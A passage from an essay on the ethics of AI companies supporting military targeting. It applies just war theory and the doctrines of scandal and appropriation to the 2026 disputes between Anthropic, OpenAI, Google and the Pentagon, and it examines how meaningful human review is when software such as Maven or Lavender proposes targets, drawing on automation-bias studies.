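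The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, in *De iure belli ac pacis* (1625), thought the opposite course was safer, and that one should abstain from war when the reasons on both sides of a grave matter are doubtful. He recommended letting subjects who had doubts pay an extra tax instead of fighting. If a ruler consulted his subjects or left them free to choose, Grotius held them to the same rules as people who go to war on their own account.

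Vitoria's reasons for excusing ordinary subjects don't apply well to an AI developer. A government can't brief every farmer, but it can brief a contractor whose staff have security clearances. The Department also negotiated with Anthropic for months, whereas nobody would have listened to a farmer's objections. OpenAI plans to join a Department working group with other AI companies, which makes it rather like one of Vitoria's advisers. But the group will discuss AI capabilities, privacy and national security, and probably not whether to bomb Iran. A developer in the group should therefore examine how the military uses AI, but it may have no more say than anyone else on whether to go to war.

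### Conscripts, volunteers and arms merchants

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) gives the best-known modern argument for excusing soldiers who fight in unjust wars. Walzer separates the decision to fight a war, for which political leaders answer, from the way soldiers fight it. Soldiers on both sides may be conscripts, patriots or victims of propaganda, so Walzer considers them moral equals, who may kill each other but must spare civilians and prisoners. He doesn't blame the German general Erwin Rommel for Hitler's aggression, and he praises him for burning an order to kill captured commandos.

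Jeff McMahan rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that soldiers who defend their country against aggression have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. An aggressor who shoots them is like a bank robber who shoots a guard and pleads self-defence because the guard drew a gun. Fear or ignorance may excuse the aggressor, but neither makes the killing permissible. McMahan points out that at most one side in a war can be in the right, and often neither is, so a soldier who knows nothing else about his war should suspect that it is unjust.

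If McMahan is right, a developer that helps an aggressor find enemy barracks helps with wrongful killing, even if every bomb hits a soldier. If Walzer is right, the soldiers who bomb the barracks do no wrong, but the developer is still helping the leaders who started the war. Walzer excuses soldiers because of the pressures they are under, and few companies face similar pressures. He also says that soldiers must refuse to kill prisoners. So neither philosopher's view supports a developer leaving every judgement to its government.

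A company would resemble a conscript if the government used the Defense Production Act to make it adapt a model, as Hegseth threatened but did not do. It resembles a volunteer when it signs a long contract before anyone knows which war will follow, as the four developers did in July 2025. A volunteer can say that he promised to obey and that no army could function if each soldier decided for himself. But a company promises to obey only if its contract says so, and it can negotiate for terms that let it withdraw.

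A developer seems most like an arms merchant, who chooses his customers and can turn down the next order. If a merchant armed an aggressor, few people would excuse him because the aggressor's foreign minister had called the cause just. Unlike most merchants, a developer may keep updating what it sold and place staff beside the users. This can bring it as close to the fighting as a volunteer soldier, though it has no soldier's duty to obey.

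The engineers themselves are more like volunteers, since OpenAI has said it won't ask employees to support Department projects if they don't want to. Vitoria would presumably have approved, since he thought nobody should fight against his conscience.

### An "outdated" theory

Vitoria assumed that some wars are just. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) largely about AI. In paragraph 192 he calls just war theory "now outdated", though he keeps "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". If Leo had abandoned the theory altogether, Catholic casuists would have lost their usual way of deciding which military acts are wrong, and without it they couldn't say what counts as cooperation in wrongdoing.

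The moral theologian Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, argues that he did not. Winright notes that Leo objects to people using the theory to justify any kind of war. Elsewhere in the letter, Leo applies its criteria himself. He wants force to be a last resort and proportionate to the aggression, and he insists that those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants. The theologians who filed a brief for Anthropic also relied on just war theory, arguing that it requires human judgement.

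The method therefore still applies, but there are fewer wars that anyone may help to fight. Vitoria allowed offensive wars to punish a serious wrong, but strict self-defence rules them out. A developer that accepts Leo's teaching would have to count more of its military work as cooperation in wrongdoing. It also could not follow Vitoria's advice to trust a ruler in a doubtful offensive war, so a government that struck first would need to give the developer good reason to think the strike was defensive.

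In January, before the encyclical and the Iran war, an essay published on Catholic Moral Theology (2026) asked whether Catholics could take part in the American military-industrial complex "at any level". It argued that the Trump administration had turned from self-defence to war-making. Even if that description is accurate, there is still a moral difference between a payroll clerk and someone who compiles target lists.

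### A rule for doubt

A developer that is unsure whether a war is just risks two mistakes, helping with an unjust war or refusing to help with a just one. Suppose, with invented figures, that helping with an unjust war would lead to 300 deaths and refusing to help with a just defence would lead to 900. Helping then does less expected harm if the war is more than 25% likely to be just. If refusing would lead to only 100 deaths, because the country faces little danger, the war must be more than 75% likely to be just. This is roughly why Vitoria was more willing to send subjects who doubted a war's justice to fight when the war was defensive. If a rival would probably help instead, both mistakes do less harm, so the threshold changes little. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save should set the threshold higher.

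A usable rule is that a developer unsure whether a war is just may trust an accountable government's judgment, but should need more evidence the more directly its help contributes to killing. It should not trust any government's assurance that attacking civilians or torturing prisoners is permissible, since these are wrong in every war. It also should not defer to the government on matters it understands better, such as how often its model mistakes a school for a barracks. The developer should state its limits before signing a contract, and if it withdraws, it should do so openly and with as much notice as the danger to victims allows.

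The rule has several weaknesses. The company assesses its own doubts, and it gets paid for as long as it stays in doubt. An outside adviser could help, but secrecy limits what the adviser can see. Governments also call nearly every war defensive, and the word is easy to apply too broadly, as Luckey's carrier group shows.

The rule also protects companies with bad values. Owners who sympathised with an aggressor could refuse to help the country it attacked and say they were acting on conscience. That country's government could buy from someone else or pass a law compelling the company to help, but both take time it may not have.

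## Can assistance be wrong because of the example it sets?

Competitors, customers and employees watch what a developer agrees to do, and some of them copy it. So a casuist who has found a good enough reason for helping still has to ask the last of the six questions, which is whether helping gives scandal, meaning that its example leads others to do wrong.

Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), starts from the Greek word *skandalon*, an obstacle that makes someone stumble. He defines scandal as "something less rightly done or said, that occasions another's spiritual downfall". He uses "occasions" because he thinks that only a person's own will can fully cause his sin. Someone who copies a bad example is therefore still responsible for what he does. The person who set the example shares the fault if he meant to lead others into wrong, or if his act was of a kind that tends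 to do so. He gives no scandal if he does right and someone envies him for it. The US bishops' (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* defines scandal more simply as "an attitude or behavior which leads another to do evil".

Neither definition depends on bad publicity. Aquinas uses a separate word, *offense*, for resentment against someone who has done wrong, and points out that people can feel it without going wrong themselves. An unpopular contract may do less harm as an example than one that nobody notices. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers boycotted ChatGPT after OpenAI signed with the Department in February 2026, and that Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. The boycotters clearly hadn't learned to accept such contracts. Google signed two months later, on terms that lawyers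 thought looser, and attracted less criticism, so its contract may be the more harmful example. A Google researcher told Nolan that the company, judging by its silence, seemed to hope that "people have moved on and this is the new normal".

### Dinner in the idol's temple

Aquinas borrows an example from St Paul, in which a Christian eats in the temple of an idol. If he doesn't intend to worship the idol, the meal isn't sinful in itself. But it looks like worship, and another Christian who sees him may be tempted to worship the idol. Aquinas concludes that the first Christian should stay away, out of love for his neighbour. By the same reasoning, help that would otherwise be permissible can be wrong because of what onlookers will learn from it.

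Suppose a developer supplies an army with target selection support and has a proportionate reason to do so, partly because it pays twenty people to check the model's suggestions against recent photographs. Competitors know about the contract but not about the checking. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the checked system still contributes to 10 wrongful deaths a year, and that the contract makes each of five competitors 30 percentage points more likely to sell an unchecked system that contributes to 40. The developer's example then adds 60 expected deaths a year. The developer is less to blame for those 60 than for the 10 its own system contributes to, since the competitors make their own choices, but if it ignored the 60 it would overlook most of the harm.

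For people who stumble through weakness or ignorance, Aquinas recommends hiding or postponing the good act until someone has explained it to them. A developer could similarly explain its decision by publishing its checks when it announces the contract, though this is difficult when the work is classified. Hiding the contract is also risky because the news can get out, as it did at Google before the deal was official. The researcher felt that Google had made the agreement "in the dark". Staff who find out this way may learn both that their employer accepts such work and that it would rather not defend it.

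### A reputation for safety

The Catechism treats scandal as graver when the person who gives it has authority or when the people who see it are weak. It mentions business leaders who make rules that encourage fraud, and it blames anyone who uses power in a way that leads others to do wrong.

An AI developer's reputation for safety gives its choices a kind of authority. If a company famous for caution sells surveillance software, executives elsewhere can tell a hesitant colleague that even the cautious company does it. People would learn little about whether surveillance is acceptable from the same sale by a careless company.

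Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon adviser quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), said that Anthropic "paved the way for these other companies" by being first onto the military's classified networks. She meant this as praise and was thinking largely of paperwork, such as filling out forms, which sets no bad example. Whether Anthropic's example led others into wrongdoing depends on what they went on to help with.

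Anthropic's limits also set an example. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees signed a letter in February asking their companies to refuse domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Like Anthropic's two exclusions, the demand does not cover support for target selection. The employees may have been responding only to that week's dispute. Still, when a trusted company refuses some uses, people tend to assume that the uses it permits are fine. The reason for a limit matters too, because a competitor who hears that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons may conclude only that it should wait for a better model.

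### What the rivals did

A public refusal can set a good example, which Christians call bearing witness. Anthropic's refusal seems to have had a small effect on its competitors, though that effect is hard to separate from everything else that was happening.

A week before Amodei's public refusal, Anthropic's competitors were already giving way. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. By 1 May, according to DefenseScoop, eight companies had agreed to classified work on terms of "lawful operational use". The Next Web calls that phrase a deliberate replacement for Anthropic's restrictions. The Department sought so many suppliers because it no longer wanted to depend on one, so Anthropic's refusal helped to reduce the effect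 of any later refusal.

OpenAI changed its contract after the backlash and says it excludes the same two uses, which is the best evidence that the refusal did some good. The backlash was probably sharper because Anthropic had just turned down similar wording. But OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before it signed, so it might have asked for the same limits anyway. Judging by Google's looser terms, any influence the refusal had did not last long.

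Other companies probably learned more from the government's punishment of Anthropic than from the company's refusal. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the supply chain label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and Nolan notes that Google can now argue that rejecting the Department's wording would be legally and commercially dangerous. In their February letter, the employees wrote that officials were playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted on a personal blog, Reece 2026). A public refusal lets other companies know that they would not be alone, which a private one cannot do. In this case, no other leading developer joined Anthropic in refusing.

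An earlier refusal had a longer-lasting effect. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The programme therefore continued, but Google then promised not to develop AI for weapons, and that promise stayed on its website until February 2025.

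Refusing can set a bad example too. In what looked like a reply to Amodei, Altman said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He would be right about a company that turned down a just defence contract out of partisanship. Anthropic, however, had kept negotiating with the same administration for months.

If a less careful supplier will take over when a developer refuses, the developer has to weigh the harm that supplier will do to people against the value of the example its refusal sets. That example is worth more if other companies have yet to decide, and very little if the developer refuses quietly or gives a reason that its competitors can easily get around.

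### Profiting from somebody else's wrong

A company can benefit from a wrong it did nothing to cause. Kaveny (2000), in *Appropriation of Evil*, calls this *appropriation* and describes it as the mirror image of cooperation. A cooperator contributes to someone else's wrong, while an appropriator uses what the wrong produced. One of her examples is an undertaker in Al Capone's Chicago who opens his business near the mob's headquarters because he expects plenty of customers. He predicts the murders but doesn't intend them, since he has no influence over them.

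Kaveny thinks the main danger is to the appropriator's own character. At worst he *ratifies* the wrong, adopting it as his own, as neo-Nazi scientists would if they used data from Nazi experiments on prisoners. Ratification is always wrong. Scientists who detest the experiments might still start to think better of them because the data are so useful, which Kaveny calls "seepage". She also warns against self-deception, as when the undertaker assures himself that he would turn Capone in if he could.

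Her example of a promotion comes closest to the events of 2026. A company offers a worker a post that is vacant only because it unjustly fired the colleague who was next in line. If Judge Lin was right that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic, the companies that picked up its business are partly in this worker's position. The D.C. Circuit, however, disagreed with Judge Lin about retaliation. The comparison also covers only business the companies gained because of the punishment, since the Department could lawfully have chosen another supplier.

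Kaveny does not say that the worker must decline, but she asks how grave the wrong was, whether the appropriator could reach the same goal another way, and whether accepting will make it easier for the wrongdoer to excuse what he did. The last question is awkward for OpenAI, because a government that can sign a replacement within hours has little reason to reconsider how it treated the first supplier. More than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief against the punishment, so they certainly did not ratify it.

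Data can raise the same problem. Suppose a developer had no part in a massacre but wants the army's strike records to tune its next targeting model. On Kaveny's approach, it counts in the developer's favour that the records are a by-product of the massacre and not the reason for it. But the developer would use them for the army's own purpose of finding people to kill. If its contract promised fresh records every month, it might even intend the strikes. Kaveny says something similar of researchers whose contract obliges an abortion clinic to deliver a fixed number of fetal remains. Anthropic's use of the Iranian handbooks case to build better detection software is very different. Kaveny compares such uses to the work of a prosecutor, whose career depends on crimes that he opposes.

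Revenue from a customer's past misuse doesn't fit her definition exactly, because the developer did help, though unknowingly. Keeping a banned user's subscription fee corrupts nobody, but it is more dangerous to keep a ministry as a customer when it supplies a tenth of the developer's income, because the developer will be slow to look for a second offence. If the developer gave away what it had earned from the first offence, it would soon find out how much it depends on the money.

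### Staying, protesting and leaving

Employees see the example their company sets, and they also set examples for one another. The Google staff who asked Pichai in April to refuse classified work included more than twenty directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). The employees were applying to themselves the casuists' old view that closer helpers need better reasons.

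About 600 people signed the petition at first and about a thousand had signed by early May, but Google went ahead with the contract. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened tech workers since then, and that Google closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Petitions are therefore much less effective as a restraint, though they still show that some of the people who build a model reject the contract. Employees can also show this without resigning. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and called it "shameful".

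Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). OpenAI said in an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within robotics and had not run the whole division. If so, she probably had no say over military contracts, and her departure removed little restraint on the company. Her reasons for leaving still reached a national audience.

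Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026) is addressed to "the researchers I trained" and others who had learned from his work. Bengio worries about humans losing control of AI, not about armies, but his reasoning applies to both. He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and he rejects the excuse that each company must win the race before a less moral one does. He also admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, which is very close to Kaveny's idea of self-deception.

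Bengio doesn't condemn people who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in their leaving, since he wants recruits for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safe AI. He is open about this, and it doesn't make him wrong. But someone who can stop a dangerous release may do more good by staying than by joining him.

Staying at an AI company can set a bad example even when everyone means well. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, on colleagues who accept that the race is happening and concentrate on doing their own work safely. Each of these thoughtful people can take the others' staying as a sign that it must be all right. Coxon publicly broke this pattern by resigning. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged afterwards, though chief executives'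 calls for a slowdown also contributed.

An organization loses a restraint when someone leaves who could block its decisions and whose successor would be more pliable. Outsiders can't easily tell how much restraint insiders provide. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026), three former safety researchers say that OpenAI fired them for warning about the dangers of AI, which the company denies. If they are right, the company had less restraint than the presence of its safety staff suggested.

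An employee could ask herself what she has stopped in the past year. If she has stopped something that her successor would have let through, she has a good reason to stay. If she has stopped nothing, and the company mentions her to nervous customers, she is mainly reassuring people about work she thinks is wrong, and staying gives scandal. Some employees both stop bad work and reassure customers. They can reduce the scandal by disagreeing openly. If the company forbids that, the case for leaving becomes much stronger.

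### Is scandal too vague to guide a company?

Almost anything a company does might encourage somebody to do wrong, so a manager could reasonably complain that the idea of scandal is useless. The Catholic Church itself has trouble applying it. America, the Jesuit magazine, describes how scandal comes up in the argument over giving Communion to politicians who support abortion rights, a dispute the bishops had not publicly settled.

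Aquinas considers this objection and replies that an act gives scandal only if it is wrong or looks wrong. A developer that sells scheduling software to a hospital therefore need not worry about imitators. He also distinguishes "little ones", who stumble through weakness or ignorance, from people like the Pharisees, who take scandal out of malice and whom one may ignore. Google and Microsoft have many lawyers to advise them, so they hardly count as little ones. A developer therefore has less to answer for when a large competitor uses it as an excuse than when a start-up or its own junior engineers follow it in good faith.

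Large competitors still matter because together they set the terms of the market. When eight companies accept the same broad wording, it is harder for a ninth to insist on limits. The Catechism also blames people who create social structures that make it almost impossible to do right.

Aquinas held that people who look after property for others, such as bishops with the Church's goods, need not give it up because someone takes scandal at a permissible act. Executives might cite this as another defence for keeping a contract for their shareholders' sake, but it would not apply if keeping the contract gave scandal. Aquinas did not allow anyone to give scandal, whether for their own benefit or on behalf of others.

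Before signing a contract, a developer could at least write down who is likely to copy it and which parts. If the developer relies on safeguards to make its help permissible but the customer won't let it describe them publicly, it should expect others to copy the help without the safeguards.

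## How much does a human decide when AI proposes targets?

Developers that supply target selection support usually rely on a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve each strike, as a safeguard. Amodei appealed to this safeguard after the Minab strike, and Anthropic's exclusion of lethal autonomous warfare depends on it. But that person makes one decision near the end of a long process, and software now does much of the work leading up to it.

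### From a drone picture to a strike

Suppose an army's drone films a lorry parked beside a warehouse. American doctrine has six steps for what may follow: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Sandboxx News, *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). Dividing the middle steps more finely makes it easier to see what people still do.

The first job is to find possible targets. Software searches the footage, along with satellite pictures, intercepted signals and other data, and marks the lorry as a possible rocket launcher. According to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited in GZERO Media (2026), more than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven. People decide where to send the drones and what the software should look for.

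An analyst must then judge whether the lorry is a launcher or a water tanker. Software compares it with earlier reports and suggests a label, and Maven lets its users confirm or reject such labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* An analyst who sees only the label and the picture behind it has little other evidence to check the label against.

The proposed target then goes through a legal check. The law of war requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military, and it forbids strikes whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how far a blast will reach and compare the address with a list of protected sites. But a commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, still has to judge without a formula whether the expected harm to the night watchman and the families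 across the road is excessive compared with the value of destroying one launcher.

Software can then rank the lorry among other targets according to the commander's priorities and help assign a weapon to it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) explains that the choice of weapon depends partly on whether the army wants to put a building out of use temporarily or destroy what is inside. For artillery, a system like Maven can suggest the unit best placed to fire. Air strikes take longer, because planning each day's flights officially takes 72 hours. In recent campaigns, staff have built most of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and mismatched versions of these files can lead to the wrong people being killed.

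An officer with the necessary authority then approves or rejects the strike. If the officer approves, Maven automatically sends the target and the order to fire to an artillery unit. After the unit fires, software helps assess the damage, and analysts decide whether to believe the result. A mistake at this stage can affect the next target list, since wrongly concluding that the strike hit a launcher may make neighbouring warehouses look suspicious too.

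With Maven, 20 soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 were copying data from one system to another, and automating that work is no loss. Others were in a position to notice that something was wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that a large group of planners with different expertise has built-in checks and balances, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer. He adds that planners now ask the software which targets are the right ones and what to attack them with.

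Staff also make terrible mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his analysts often left a lot of information "on the floor" because there were too few of them. Some of that information might have shown that a building was full of civilians.

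### What the list settles in advance

Suppose software assesses 200 sites in a day and shows an officer the 40 it ranks highest (invented figures). The officer studies all 40 and rejects two. Formally, a human decided every strike, but no person looked at the 160 sites the software left out. If the fortieth site was an ammunition depot under a block of flats and the forty-first was a similar depot in an empty field, the officer approved the fortieth without learning that there was a safer choice.

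The officer's power is therefore mostly a veto, which can stop a proposal they recognise as bad but can't add a good option that the system never showed them.

The form of a proposal also affects how much the analyst decides. If the system reports that a man has changed phones twice and belongs to a chat group with a known fighter, the analyst will probably ask what else could explain those facts. A score such as "militant, 87 out of 100" instead gives the analyst a conclusion to start from, and the analyst then needs a reason to overturn it. The score also looks like a measurement, but it may only reflect how closely the man resembles other people someone once labelled as militants.

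Approving a strike can also be easier than refusing one. If an officer refuses to strike a real launcher, it may fire on the officer's own side, and everyone will know who refused. If the officer approves a strike on a farmer, the army may record the farmer as a dead militant, and nobody will correct the file. A careful officer can resist this pressure, but the software doesn't remove it, and a high score makes a refusal harder to explain.

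### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that designers let commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, though people often read it that way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that operators need not be in constant control of a weapon, and that "appropriate" has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right amount of judgement varies with the circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that also calls "appropriate"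 a flexible term. There is some sense in this, because a ship's crew defending itself against a salvo of missiles has seconds to act and few civilians nearby, while a planner choosing a building in a town has more time and more civilians to consider. But a flexible standard is hard to break, which also makes it hard for a supplier to rely on.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If software picks a warehouse from thousands of buildings and an officer agrees in twenty seconds, the officer has selected the warehouse under this definition, so the missile fired at it counts as semi-autonomous.

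The directive barely covers the software that proposed the warehouse. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and in practice people still read it as covering the drone or missile that delivers the force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should also cover software that commands weapons, if the software can select and engage targets by itself. Even that change would leave out a system that proposes targets and then waits for approval.

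A provision in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further by requiring the Pentagon to write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for developing targets and choosing weapons. The Senate committee's version, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The House wording does more to close the gap, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be as flexible in a statute as it is in a directive.

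In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for keeping the use of AI consistent with American civil liberties and privacy law, and it calls throughout for faster adoption.

Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covers an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines. The watchdog surveyed projects that included weapons with target recognition. American allies word their requirements differently, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain, for instance, asks for "context-appropriate human involvement",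 which is hardly more precise than the American wording.

### Twenty seconds per name

The best-known evidence of how review can work in practice comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published two investigations in +972 Magazine and Local Call that drew on anonymous intelligence officers. The first concerned Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that proposes buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation's summary, Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory".

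The second investigation concerned Lavender, which proposes people as targets. According to Fortune (2024), it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names at one point. Somebody must have chosen the minimum score for the list. Lowering it by a few points could add thousands of people, and an officer reviewing one name at a time would never see that decision.

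The officers told Abraham that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Yet officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and Longreads (2024) quotes one who described the staff as a "rubber stamp". Confirming that a target was male could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man.

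At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. Spending an hour on each would have taken about 20 officers a full working year.

Abraham explained on Democracy Now! that a third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they were at home, often with their families. An officer could therefore spend the 20 seconds deciding whether to kill a man when software had already influenced when the army would attack, and so who else would be in the building.

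The Israeli army disputes much of this. The AI Incident Database reproduces a report in which the army "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The army also said that its rules require that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify targets. This contradicts Abraham's sources, who said that officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or at the machine's reasons. Fortune could not verify the sources' account, and the army has an obvious interest in its own. But in November 2023 the army acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace", and officers under pressure could skip an examination even if the rules required it. Several officers described the same habit, which is decent evidence that it existed, though the exact figures are less certain.

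### The pace in Iran

Less is known about how American staff reviewed targets in Iran. The campaign hit about 1,000 targets in its first day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, or about 500 targets a day. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic. Manson says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models such as Claude, and 5,000 afterward.

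Dividing reviewers' hours by the number of targets gives a rough idea of the time available for each one. The table uses an invented figure of 120 hours of review a day, from ten reviewers working twelve-hour shifts, because the real figure is secret.

| Pace | Targets a day | Review time per target (ten reviewers assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley's figure for Iran | 500 | About 14 minutes |
| First day in Iran; Maven's capacity before language models | 1,000 | About 7 minutes |
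| Maven's capacity with language models | 5,000 | About 86 seconds |
| Pace at which reviewers would have 20 seconds each, as reported for Lavender | 21,600 | 20 seconds |

With a hundred reviewers, every time in the last column would be ten times as long. To give each of 5,000 proposals a full hour, an army would need about 417 reviewers a day, which would erase most of the saving in staff. An army can therefore get the software's promised speed only if it accepts shorter checks or employs many more reviewers. A processed target is also not necessarily struck, and staff may discard most of what Maven produces.

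The averages may understate the care that staff took, because planners often prepare fixed targets such as air bases years before a war. An officer who approves one of these in a minute relies on months of earlier work. Generals have always relied on subordinates in this way, and a short final check can be reasonable when other people have already examined the target carefully. The short check becomes a problem if software has replaced those people, or if their work is out of date, as it seems to have been at Minab.

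Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true, but it doesn't establish how long the humans had or what they saw. The British think tank RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran still unclear (*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*). At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough, because AI shortens the time in which anyone could intervene (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

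The army wants to make decisions faster. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes an earlier study of Maven that gives the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Many of these decisions would be minor, and a commander could delegate some of them, but nobody could think about each one at that rate.

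### Experiments on advice about killing

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking *automation bias*. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to targeting, two studies with more than 500 people in all. Participants watched a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to launch a simulated missile.

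The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed themselves in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, and their final answers were substantially worse. Someone who starts at 70% and gives way in six out of ten disagreements with a tossed coin would end up right only 58% of the time. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and a more humanlike robot gained only slightly more trust.

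The participants were students and online volunteers, not soldiers. The task was deliberately hard and gave them no evidence to check, so those unsure of their memory had some reason to listen to a second opinion. The studies show that people defer heavily when they have no independent evidence, even in decisions about killing. An officer who has 20 seconds and a score is in that position, unlike one who has an hour to review the original intercepts.

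Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The respondents were members of the public making hypothetical choices. Still, the result is a problem for armies that plan to prevent excessive trust with a short training course, because such a course may give soldiers only a little knowledge.

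Recent studies of doctors, who make life-and-death decisions in their work, support this worry. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of automation bias with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Since the advice was wrong on only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The sample was small and the trial did not involve real patients, but the doctors were qualified, trained in using AI and free to ignore the advice.

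A smaller effect appeared among pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The pathologists could look at the tissue themselves, which probably explains much of the difference from Holbrook's volunteers.

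The order in which people judge and see the AI's advice also matters. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the guilt of defendants in imaginary cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before forming their own opinion. An army could therefore have its analysts record a judgement of the lorry before the software shows them its label. This would help but not solve the problem, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and then gave way. It would also slow the analysts down, and the army bought the software to save time.

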